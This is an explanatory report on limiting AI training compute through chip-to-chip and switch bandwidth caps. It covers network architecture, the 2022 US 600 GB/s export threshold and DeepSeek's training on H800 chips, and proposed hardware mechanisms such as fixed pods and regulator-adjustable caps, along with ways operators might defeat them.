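# Limiting AI Computing Power at the Switch and the Chip-to-Chip Link

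## How AI chips are connected and where a limit could sit

A large AI model consists of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. This takes far too much arithmetic for one chip. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) estimated the minimum number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. It would take 102 chips to store the parameters and the values that training keeps alongside each of them, not counting working memory for the calculations. Finishing the arithmetic within 60 days would take 18,478 chips, and Meta reported using more than 16,000. All of these chips exchange results throughout training, over cables, switches and network cards.

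The network is a possible place for regulation. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms because they can detect, count and withhold chips, and only a few firms make them. One enforcement mechanism they listed was "compute caps" that rest on physical limits on chip-to-chip networking. They offered it as an illustration, and they disagreed among themselves about which of their mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. The caps are meant to let chips exchange data quickly only within a small group, so that nobody can easily pool thousands of them for one training run. Whether this works depends on what the chips send each other and by which route.

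### The path of a gradient

At each step of training, different chips work on different pieces of text. Each chip computes a gradient, which gives the correction to every parameter that would improve the model on its piece. The chips then sum their gradients so they all apply the same correction.

The sum travels over two networks. The faster one, the scale-up fabric, connects a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain, so tightly that they can read each other's memory. The scale-out fabric is slower and connects many such groups into one cluster. Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) that uses both. It already runs at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

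In that rack, a gradient starts in the GPU's memory, whose bandwidth Nvidia rates at up to 22 terabytes per second (TB/s). It leaves the GPU over NVLink, the scale-up fabric, and arrives at a packet switch, a device that reads the address on each packet and forwards it to the right port. The rack contains 36 NVLink switch chips, and any GPU can reach any of the other 71 in a single hop. The switches can also sum gradients, which Nvidia says cuts the operation's traffic by up to half.

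To reach another rack, data must go through a network interface card (NIC), which connects a server to the scale-out fabric. The usual technique is remote direct memory access. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this technique moves data from one machine's memory to another's without involving either operating system, and that a variant for GPUs also bypasses the main processor. A limit in the server's operating system could therefore stop a connection from being set up, but it could not control the data sent once the connection existed.

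A data processing unit (DPU) is a NIC with its own processor and software. Nvidia's BlueField-4 puts a 64-core processor next to the network chip and runs security, storage and management services there, isolated from the server's own software. Gradients normally go through the plain NICs, but the DPU is relevant because it lets whoever runs a shared cluster control what a tenant can reach, even when the tenant has the whole server.

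The gradient passes from the NIC to a leaf switch, which serves nearby racks, and then up to a spine switch. In the largest clusters it also passes through a core switch. It then travels back down to a NIC and a GPU in the other rack. These are packet switches too, either Ethernet or InfiniBand. Optical circuit switches, by contrast, steer light between fibres without reading any address. Unlike the rack, this network has no natural boundary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives k³/4 as the number of endpoints that a three-level network of this kind can join at full bandwidth, where k is the number of ports on each switch. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch chip has 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so a three-level network of these chips could join 524,288 endpoints.

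Published NVLink speeds are in bytes per second and count both directions together, while network port speeds are in bits per second (eight bits to the byte) and count one direction. A rule with a numerical threshold has to state which convention it follows. The table converts Nvidia's figures to bytes per second in one direction, except for memory, where the figure is the total.

| Stage | Part | Bandwidth |
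|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | HBM4 | up to 22 TB/s per GPU |
| GPU to GPU in the rack | NVLink 6 and its switches | 1.8 TB/s per GPU |
| GPU to attached devices | PCIe Gen6, a general-purpose bus | 128 GB/s per interface |
| Rack to scale-out fabric | ConnectX-9 NICs | 200 GB/s per GPU |
| Between racks | Spectrum-6 packet switch | 12.8 TB/s per switch chip, across all ports |

The PCIe interface is narrower than the network ports beyond it, so a single GPU may not reach the 200 GB/s port speed in practice. At that port speed, the bandwidth per GPU falls by a factor of nine at the edge of the rack. This factor depends on the vendor's design. For the earlier GB200 NVL72, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 900 GB/s inside the rack and a 400 Gb/s card for traffic out of it, a factor of eighteen. AMD's Helios rack also joins 72 GPUs in one hop, and AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026)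 lists the same total bandwidth inside the rack as Nvidia's, 260 TB/s. Each GPU has up to 2.4 Tb/s going out, so the factor is about six if AMD counts both directions in its total, as Nvidia does.

### Four ways to divide the work

Developers split a training run among chips in four ways, usually several at once, and each way loads the two fabrics differently.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. The copies exchange gradients once per step. Xu and colleagues identify this as the main case in which the number of parameters directly determines the amount of traffic. Much of the exchange can run while the chips are still computing, so data parallelism can extend across racks, and it accounts for much of the scale-out traffic.

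Tensor parallelism splits individual layers of a model across several chips, so that they share one matrix multiplication. The chips must combine their partial results many times per step, and the next calculation cannot begin until they have. Duan and colleagues note that it is hard to fill this wait with other work, which is why developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server. In current racks, its traffic belongs on the scale-up fabric.

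Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. Each group passes its output to the next, and corrections come back the other way. Data moves between groups only where one run of layers ends and the next begins, so the slower links of the scale-out fabric can carry it.

Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model across chips. Such a model contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so every chip may have to send data to every other at short notice and in uneven amounts. This favours the scale-up fabric, but if the experts fill several racks, the same kind of traffic also crosses the scale-out fabric.

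Tensor and pipeline parallelism both exchange activations, the intermediate results of the model's layers. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives their size as number of sequences × sequence length × model width × bytes per value. One sequence of 8,192 tokens in a model of width 8,192, at two bytes per value, comes to 134 megabytes. Sending that takes 0.07 milliseconds over a Rubin GPU's NVLink connection and 0.7 milliseconds through its NICs. A pipeline makes this transfer once in each direction at each cut. Tensor parallelism makes a similar transfer several times in every layer, and a large model has dozens of layers.

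### What it costs to sum the gradients

The operation that sums the gradients and leaves every chip with the same result is the all-reduce. The standard textbook version arranges N chips in a ring and cuts each chip's gradient, of total size D, into N pieces. In each round a chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece. After N−1 rounds every chip holds one piece that is fully summed. Another N−1 rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes the same two phases in the communication library that Nvidia supplies for its GPUs. Each round moves D/N, so each chip sends

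$$\frac{2(N-1)}{N} \times D$$

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, the gradients take up D = 140 GB, at two bytes each. In an all-reduce across 8 chips, each chip sends 1.75 × 140 = 245 GB. Across 8,000 chips, each sends 1.99975 × 140, or just under 280 GB. Using a thousand times as many chips therefore raises the load per chip by only 14%, and the load never reaches 2D however many chips are added. The 8-chip all-reduce would take at least 0.14 seconds over NVLink at 1.8 TB/s, and the 8,000-chip all-reduce would take 1.4 seconds at the NICs' 200 GB/s.

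A cap on link speed slows a ring of 8,000 chips hardly more than a ring of 8, which makes it an awkward way to regulate cluster size. Delay does grow with the number of chips, N. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) adds 2(N−1) times the delay of one round to the transfer time, which means 14 delays for 8 chips and 15,998 for 8,000. But Nvidia's library can also arrange the servers in a tree, and the delay between servers then grows only with the logarithm of their number.

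A real cluster also would not use the simple ring, partly because one chip cannot hold the whole job. The estimates of Xu and colleagues for Llama work out at 16 bytes of stored data per parameter during training, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 TB before any working memory, and a Rubin GPU has 288 GB. Developers therefore spread the parameters over several chips. In full sharding, each chip keeps only its own slice of the parameters and fetches the rest when it needs them. According to Duan and colleagues, this raises communication to one and a half times that of ordinary data parallelism.

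A cluster can also sum in two stages. The chips of each fast group first add up their gradients over the scale-up fabric, and each ends up responsible for one slice. Only the slices then go out through the NICs. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) analyses this arrangement for servers with g GPUs, where each GPU handles 1/g of the data over its own ring of NICs. With M groups, the load that each chip puts on the scale-out fabric falls to

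$$\frac{2(M-1)}{M} \times \frac{D}{g}$$

With the 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 groups of 8 chips, each chip sends 35 GB over the slow network. On 111 racks of 72, nearly the same number of chips, each sends 3.9 GB, which the NICs could move in about 20 milliseconds. A larger fast group reduces the traffic per chip, but the total leaving each group stays close to 280 GB. A bandwidth cap per chip is therefore quite different from a cap per group, and it gets weaker as racks get bigger.

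All these figures are for one synchronisation of one model. They grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, would need forty times as much for a full gradient. They also grow with how often the chips synchronise, which is set in software.

### Three things a rule could limit

A rule could limit the **size of the fast group**, the number of chips in one scale-up domain. The Nvidia and AMD racks have 72 chips per group, but manufacturers also sell smaller groups. ASUS (2026), for example, offers servers built on Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin board alongside the full rack. A small group hurts tensor and expert parallelism first, and it increases the gradient traffic per chip on the slower network. Operators could still join a thousand small groups through their NICs.

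A peer cap is a separate limit on a chip's **permitted peers**, meaning which chips, or how many, it may exchange data with. Limiting only the number of peers would achieve little, because 8,000 chips with two peers each can still form one ring, in which each chip sends to one neighbour and receives from the other. Communication in real training is nearly as sparse. Duan and colleagues cite an analysis of a 175-billion-parameter model in which 99% of GPU pairs carried no traffic. To limit the size of a cluster, the rule has to define a closed group, such as a set of chips that the manufacturer fixes at assembly or a set that holds the right encryption keys.

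The limit must also close every route out of the group. Some networks deliberately omit direct links between certain GPUs and have other GPUs forward the data over the scale-up fabric, so two chips without a direct link may still be able to communicate. A Rubin GPU can also send data out through the rack's CPUs, to which it connects at 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. A peer cap on NVLink alone would leave that route and the NICs open.

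Finally, a rule could limit the **bandwidth between groups**. Governance proposals often use the term "pod" for a group of chips with fast links inside and restricted links to the outside. A bandwidth cap on the pod's outside links slows large runs without forbidding any connection, so its effect depends on the level of the cap and on how much communication the developer can do without. Some restriction of this kind is already normal. The 24,000-GPU cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B had a 7:1 oversubscription ratio at its core layer, meaning the switches below could send up seven times as much traffic as the core could carry. Meta accepted this restriction to save money and still trained a leading model of its time.

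Any of these limits has to sit in some part: the chip, the scale-up switch, the NIC or DPU, the scale-out switch. The operator, who owns or runs the cluster, may want to get around it, and a verifier, the outside party who checks compliance, has to be able to tell. Four questions therefore apply to every rule, proposal and product in this field:

1. What is the limit on: the size of the fast group, the permitted peers, or the bandwidth between groups?
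2. Who makes the part that enforces it?
3. Who configures that part?
4. Can an operator build a useful cluster without it?

AMD's rack shows why the last two are needed. Its management software can divide the 72 GPUs into isolated partitions, which AMD calls vPods, so the hardware and software for a kind of peer cap are already on the market. But the customer sets up these partitions to separate its own workloads and can remove them, so they don't limit the customer. The rack is also relevant to the fourth question because it connects as many GPUs as Nvidia's without using NVLink switches. Any operator able to buy AMD's rack could therefore avoid a limit that existed only in Nvidia's switches.

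## The 600 GB/s export threshold and the H800

The United States introduced a legal limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth in October 2022 and dropped it about a year later. It remains the only real trial of such a limit. The rule was an export control that applied to individual chips and determined which ones a seller needed a licence to ship to China.

### A test with two parts

The wording is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which carries the name of the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls. The rule added an entry numbered 3A090 to the list of controlled goods. A chip fell under it if two conditions held together:

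$$B \ge 600 \text{ GB/s} \quad \text{and} \quad b \times \text{TOPS} \ge 4{,}800$$

B is the data rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, counting both directions but excluding connections to working memory. TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers the chip processes. A chip scored 4,800 if it performed 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If it could work at several precisions, its highest score counted. Most applications to ship such a chip to China faced a presumption of denial.

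The control applied only if both conditions held, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering B without changing the chip's arithmetic speed. Nvidia did this twice for Chinese customers, turning the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. The scores below are Nvidia's published speeds multiplied by the bit length.

| Chip | NVLink, both directions | Processing score | Met the 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
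| A100 | 600 GB/s | about 5,000 | yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | about 5,000 | no |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | about 15,800 | yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | about 15,800 | no |

The H800 scored more than three times the processing threshold but still needed no licence under this entry. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia also made the H800 slower than the H100 at 64-bit calculations, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training AI models. This did not lower the H800's score, which was based on the precision that gave a chip its highest result.

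It is less clear how Nvidia lowered the bandwidth. NVLink on both generations consists of links of 50 GB/s each, 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100, so 400 GB/s would correspond to eight links. Zhao and colleagues give the lower speed but don't explain whether Nvidia disabled links in the silicon, connected fewer of them on the board or locked them in firmware. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a setting that the customer could switch back would not have been enough. The PCIe bus also counted towards the total, so NVLink had to stay some way below 600 GB/s.

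The Bureau of Industry and Security took a chip's transfer rate to be the highest figure that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so exporters did not have to measure it. This made the rule easy to apply, but it gave outside parties no way to check a chip already installed in a data centre.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on the slower chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight (DeepSeek, 2024). The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The main training stage covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took just under two months, or 2.664 million GPU-hours. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.6 million, which excludes earlier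 research and test runs.

Inside a server, NVLink carried 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 was usable. Between servers, each GPU had its own 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) InfiniBand card. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe the eight cards per server as compensation for the slower NVLink. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server also has eight, so DeepSeek was making full use of ordinary equipment.

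Most of the difficulty came from the experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to cross the InfiniBand network. Each token needs eight out of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the eight were on eight different servers, the token's data would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore changed the model so that its router can choose experts on at most four servers for each token. The data crosses InfiniBand once for each server, arrives at the GPU in the same position as the sender, and then travels over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. This limit halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic.

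This arrangement relies on NVLink being faster than InfiniBand, which it still was. DeepSeek calculated that, with usable NVLink 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, a token could use an average of 3.2 experts per server without extra delay. That allows about 13 experts across four servers, and the model uses eight. Even the reduced NVLink therefore had spare capacity for expert traffic, and the bottleneck was InfiniBand, whose speed the chip's redesign had not changed.

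Even with restricted routing, communication took roughly as long as computation. DeepSeek used a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to overlap the two. DualPipe feeds data into the pipeline from both ends. It pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another and splits each into four steps: attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' calculation, and collecting the results. While a GPU computes one batch, it can send data for the other. According to DeepSeek, this completely hides both the expert traffic and the traffic between pipeline stages. Each GPU has to keep two copies of its share of the parameters, but this takes little extra memory because the experts are spread across so many GPUs. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.

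### What the limit cost

The most visible drawback was the loss of processor cores. During training, up to 20 of each H800's streaming multiprocessors (the units that do a GPU's calculations) forwarded data between the two networks, added up results and converted number formats. An H100-class chip has 132 of these units, so up to about 15% of them were unavailable for the model's own arithmetic.

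The export rule does not explain all of this extra work. Zhao and colleagues trace it to the difference in speed between NVLink and InfiniBand, which is larger on an uncapped H100, at about 9:1, than on the H800, at 4:1. They recommend hardware that handles both networks through one interface, which would help H100 owners too.

Tensor parallelism is a stronger candidate. Zhao and colleagues report that they avoided it in training because the limited NVLink made it inefficient. Transfer times support this explanation. The 134-megabyte transfer of activations from the previous section takes 0.30 milliseconds at the H100's one-way NVLink speed and 0.67 milliseconds at the H800's, and each layer needs several such transfers.

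To train without tensor parallelism, DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere. It recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the parameters in the main processor's memory. But the 2024 report calls tensor parallelism "costly" and doesn't give the export rule as the reason, so DeepSeek might have avoided it on H100s as well.

Comparing how fully DeepSeek and Meta used their GPUs gives a rough check on the overall loss. Zhao and colleagues put DeepSeek's training at about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 386 trillion operations per second for each GPU, or 39% of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B on H100s. The comparison favors DeepSeek, which did most of its multiplication in an 8-bit format that can run twice as fast, so the gain from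 lower precision could mask a real loss. Isolating the effect of the cap would require the same training run on H100s, which neither paper includes.

The engineering effort is harder to quantify. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software, down to low-level GPU instructions, and designed the model to suit the network. A less capable team would probably have lost more.

### What it failed to prevent

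DeepSeek finished the training run without a serious interruption. By its own evaluations, the resulting model was the strongest openly available base model of December 2024, and the chat version performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading closed models. Some of this performance reflects good data and model design, but the bandwidth limit did not keep a Chinese developer away from the frontier of the time.

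The threshold also did not limit the number of chips in a cluster. DeepSeek's InfiniBand network consisted of eight parallel networks, one for each GPU position in a server. Each had two levels of 64-port switches and could connect 2,048 endpoints, so the whole network had room for 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek deployed only a little over two thousand because of unspecified "policy and regulatory constraints". A likely reason is a shortage of chips, since the next version of the export rule covered the H800 itself. Slower NVLink cannot be the explanation, because the network between servers ran at full speed.

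### Why the Commerce Department dropped the test

That version came in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek-V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that the agency had learned of more chips whose capability for training AI models was "nearly comparable" to that of chips it already controlled. The A800 and H800 fit this description. A bureau press release attributed the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" from the test to public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The law firm Baker McKenzie read the changes as a response to workarounds.

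In the 2023 document, the agency answered a commenter's request for a clearer definition of the transfer rate by saying that it was retaining this parameter. The reply looks like a drafting error, because the new thresholds in the same document contain no transfer rate and the press release confirms its removal.

The agency kept the processing score, under the new name of total processing performance, and added performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The revised entry has two tiers:

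- The stricter tier covers chips with a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 together with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Sellers could ship chips in the lower tier to China after notifying the agency, which had 25 days to object. All four chips in the table above score more than 4,800, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption when the rule took effect in November 2023.

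The Bureau of Industry and Security added density to stop buyers from purchasing a larger number of small chips that would be equally powerful in combination. Limiting the connections between chips could also address this, but the agency chose to control a wider range of chips instead. The same rule did ask the public for technical ways to prevent large-scale training on controlled chips.

### From the H20 to the H200

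Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fit the new thresholds as closely as the H800 had fit the old ones. Its processing score is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 line, and its large die keeps its performance density low. The rules no longer capped link bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's processing score but more than twice its link speed.

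Link speed briefly became a criterion for export controls again in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that month that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government set this requirement in an instruction to one company, and it agreed to license sales again that summer.

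The H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has a processing score far above 4,800. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of denial for applications to sell chips of this class to China with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Like the 2023 thresholds, these conditions don't limit the speed of the links between chips, and the H200 has the full 900 GB/s. These figures are from the start of 2026 and may change later in the year, since Washington has revised its chip rules almost every year since 2022.

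### Switches and network cards

The export rules of 2022 and 2023 mostly did not restrict the network between servers. One commenter asked how to classify a router or switch component powerful enough to meet the thresholds for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router or switch as a computer. It added that a separate category, for equipment with encryption functions, could cover some of these products. The AI chip entry did not restrict switch chips on the basis of bandwidth alone.

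A link-speed threshold of 150 GB/s remained in another entry, 3A991, which covers less sensitive electronics. The 2022 rule placed chips there if they reached that speed over all inputs and outputs, again excluding working memory. The 2023 rule describes a change only to the entry's technical notes. This anti-terrorism control applied in 2022 to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so it did not restrict ordinary sales to China.

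US rules also control exports by use. An exporter needs a licence to supply certain goods for a supercomputer in China, and the rules define a supercomputer by its total computing power within a given volume. A switch could therefore need a licence because of where it is going. In principle this control comes closer to limiting cluster size than the 600 GB/s test did, but it is difficult to verify. One commenter pointed out that an operator could buy a smaller installation and later upgrade it quietly with parts from other suppliers. Another noted that Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad, a concern that the Bureau of Industry and Security shared.

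### Whether the H800 discredits bandwidth caps

DeepSeek's success does not show that capping bandwidth can't work, mainly because the 600 GB/s threshold was high compared with the bandwidth of network cards. A 400 Gb/s card counts as 100 GB/s when both directions are included, so a chip without NVLink could have used five and stayed under the threshold. DeepSeek's GPUs had one each. Even the network cards in Nvidia's current Rubin rack, which provide 400 GB/s per GPU counting both directions, would fit below the threshold if nothing else counted towards it.

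To comply, Nvidia reduced the speed of NVLink, the fastest link, and left the slower link between servers unchanged. The effect on gradient traffic can be estimated using the two-stage sum from the previous section, for a model with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 servers of eight chips. Each chip sends 245 GB over NVLink, which takes 0.54 seconds on an H100 and 1.2 seconds on an H800. The 35 GB sent between servers takes 0.7 seconds on either chip. The cap lengthens the whole sum from about 1.2 to 1.9 seconds, though much of this communication can overlap with computation.

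A limit on traffic between groups would act on the 35 GB instead. The H800 case doesn't show how low that limit would have to be to block a large training run, because nobody restricted DeepSeek's InfiniBand. Estimates by Zhao and colleagues suggest that this link matters, though for running a model rather than training it. In their idealised estimate, a model like DeepSeek-V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user over 50 GB/s InfiniBand cards, against about 1,200 if all the traffic could use the 900 GB/s links of a 72-GPU rack. They have not tested these figures, which assume that communication is the only bottleneck.

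The H800 provides the only evidence, though weak, from a large training run that a bandwidth limit set by the manufacturer can hold after the chips have left its control. Nvidia made the part that enforced the limit and set it before sale, and the customer, DeepSeek, had a strong interest in undoing it. DeepSeek redesigned its model and software around the slower links and reports 160 GB/s of usable bandwidth, which is consistent with a working cap. The evidence is weak because a company that had found a way to restore the missing bandwidth might not have published it.

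## RAND's proposal to fix which chips may communicate

In the October 2023 rule that ended the 600 GB/s test, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of AI chips to train large, potentially dangerous models. Manufacturers had reason to be interested, because the agency might exempt chips with a suitable limit from the export controls.

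In one example, a manufacturer would sell AI chips, CPUs and network cards together as a set, with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with each other. Data entering the set, leaving it, or both would be limited to 1 GB/s. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key stored in a tamperproof part of its silicon.

Restricting one direction is enough, because every set in a joint training run has to both send its own gradients and receive the total. At 1 GB/s, sending the 140 GB of gradients from the earlier 70-billion-parameter example takes at least 140 seconds. Without the restriction, 256 chips with one 400 Gb/s card each could send them in about a hundredth of a second.

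RAND, a US policy research organisation, took up the question in January 2024 in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. The paper's subtitle repeats the wording of the agency's request. According to its abstract, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper discusses two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips, along with possible attacks and protections against them. One of the mechanisms is the fixed set.

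### How a fixed set would work

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Kulp wrote with a larger group a year later, returns to the idea. It describes a pod in which each chip is authorised at assembly to connect only to the other chips in the pod. A hardware root of trust, a small protected circuit that checks identities and firmware, would secure these connections. The chips would also test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an added chip, and stop working if they found any. The pod's link to the outside would be too slow for several pods to train a model together easily.

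A fixed set therefore limits both which chips may communicate and the bandwidth between groups. The manufacturer or assembler configures the set before sale, but the operator then has physical possession of the equipment and may have a strong motive to tamper with it. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that holds against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

Repairs are a more ordinary problem, because a fixed set is supposed to stay the same but chips and network equipment in large clusters fail regularly. If one chip in twenty failed each year, a 64-chip pod would lose about three a year. The manufacturer could include spares, but four spares would make it a 68-chip pod unless they stayed locked until needed. It could also authorise replacement chips remotely, but then the set would no longer really be fixed.

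O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question. They also don't know how a verifier could remotely confirm that a pod is intact, or what pod size and outside bandwidth would be appropriate. Kulp, one of the paper's three lead authors, is also an originator of the fixed set.

### The adjustable cap

The same paper describes an alternative, the adjustable cap, which a regulator could change after the chips have been sold. It would work as follows:

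1. Each AI chip has a secure cryptographic identity. In practice this would be a private key that never leaves the chip, with a public key that others can use to check its signatures.
2. Before two chips exchange data, each verifies the other's identity.
3. Each chip enforces a cap on the number of chips it may communicate with. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change, presumably by signing the new limit with its own key.
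4. The chips periodically check the cap. If the regulator has lowered it, they automatically restrict or shut down communication with other chips.
5. A chip that detects tampering stops working.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the cap in the third step inconsistently, in one place as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips and in another as a limit on how many chips each one can communicate with. Only the first would limit the size of a cluster, since chips with just two peers each can form a ring of any size. To enforce that limit, the regulator would have to sign a list of members for each group or give each group its own key.

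The same applies when the regulator lowers the cap, say from 64 chips to 32. If each chip dropped peers independently, the resulting groups could overlap and still connect the whole cluster, so the regulator would need to assign new groups. Any training run that spanned the old group would stop, and the operator would have to restart it from a saved copy on fewer chips.

An operator might also block the message that lowers the cap, or replay an old message that set a higher cap. The regulator could counter blocking by issuing limits that expire unless it renews them. It could counter replay by numbering its messages and having each chip refuse any message with a lower number than the last. These defenses would require a trustworthy clock and a counter that can only go up, which O'Gara and colleagues list among the components for hardware mechanisms. But they leave open whether remote adjustment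 is possible without creating a weakness that even moderately resourced attackers could exploit.

### Port, network card or switch

Both designs need some part to block the forbidden traffic. Suppose a hall contains 1,024 AI chips, divided into 16 pods by a cap of 64 chips per pod. The chips are in 128 servers of eight, and each chip has its own 400 Gb/s NIC. A two-level network of 64-port switches connects them at full bandwidth. It has 32 leaf switches, with 32 chips on each, and 16 spine switches. Each pod occupies eight servers and two leaf switches.

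| | Link port on the AI chip | NIC or DPU | Standalone switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Cryptographic identity of the chip at the other end | Addresses that its own server communicates with | Addresses on the packets that pass through it |
| Units to trust in the hall | 1,024 chips | 1,024 NICs | 32 leaf switches |
| Use in existing clusters | Only if a firmware update can add the check | Yes, with new settings or new cards | Yes, with new settings or new switches |
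| Effect of replacing the part | A new chip of the same type brings the limit with it, but needs authorisation to join the pod | An ordinary card removes the limit | An ordinary switch removes the limit |

A cap enforced on the chip has to cover every connection to other chips. NVLink connects only the eight chips inside each of these servers, and the other 56 chips in the pod are reachable only through PCIe and the NICs. A check on the NVLink ports alone would therefore have no effect on a 64-chip limit.

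O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data that AI chips send and controlling who gets the keys. The hall could use 16 keys, one for each pod. Chips in different pods could not read each other's data, whatever route it took, so the verifier would not need to trust the NICs or switches. But switches that sum gradients along the way would also need the key. The H100 already has encryption hardware for PCIe, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation also encrypts NVLink. Without such hardware, chips could challenge each other to prove their identity at random intervals, but O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure.

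**On the NIC**, the cap would be a list of the pod's addresses, and the card would drop packets to or from any other address. But an address does not prove which chip is behind it, and a NIC has no overview of the cluster. A DPU could keep the list out of reach of the server's own software, and the next section covers a prototype. Using one DPU per server would also cut the number of trusted units from 1,024 to 128, but all the gradient traffic would have to pass through the DPUs instead of the plain NICs.

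The main weakness is that an operator can replace a NIC or add a second card that the verifier doesn't know about. The AI chip could reject unauthorised cards, but this would again require changing the chip.

Enforcing the cap **on the switch** requires trusting the fewest units. All traffic between servers passes through a leaf switch, so the 16 spine switches don't need to enforce it. Switches can already filter traffic by address, and a cooperative operator could apply the cap to an existing hall without buying new hardware. An uncooperative operator could remove it just as easily, so the verifier would have to control the settings or get trustworthy reports of them. The verifier would also have to inspect the cabling, because the operator could build a second network that bypasses the leaf switches.

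*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a version that inspectors could check more easily. Special network equipment would have a physical switch with only two settings, a very low bandwidth such as 1 Mb/s and a standard high bandwidth such as 400 Gb/s. In the example hall, 16 of these devices would be enough if the operator rewired the network so that each pod had only one exit. At 1 Mb/s, sending 140 GB of gradients would take 13 days. The same link could carry about 31,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, so a pod could still answer questions for many users.

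The paper recommends setting separate limits for input and output according to what the operator says the pod is for. It also notes that a pod needs to be large enough to run the models its owner is allowed to use. Llama 3 405B takes up 810 GB at 16-bit precision, more than the 640 GB of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s.

Newer racks make small caps harder to enforce from outside the chip. NVLink joins all 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack before any data reaches a NIC or a scale-out switch, so neither could enforce a 64-chip cap there. The limit would have to be in the GPUs or the NVLink switches.

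### Breaking one device per pod

O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker would need to compromise only a few devices, because separate clusters could each average their own gradients and then exchange the results through those devices. In the hall, the attacker would need to compromise only 16 of the 1,024 NICs, one in each of the 16 pods.

The loss of speed would be tolerable. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each pod would have to send about 263 GB through its compromised 50 GB/s card, which would take a little over five seconds. A training step on four million tokens requires about 1.7 billion billion operations, using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The hall would perform these in about four seconds at the rate DeepSeek achieved on its H800s. Even if communication and computation did not overlap, the hall would train at nearly half its normal speed, or about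 seven times as fast as a single pod.

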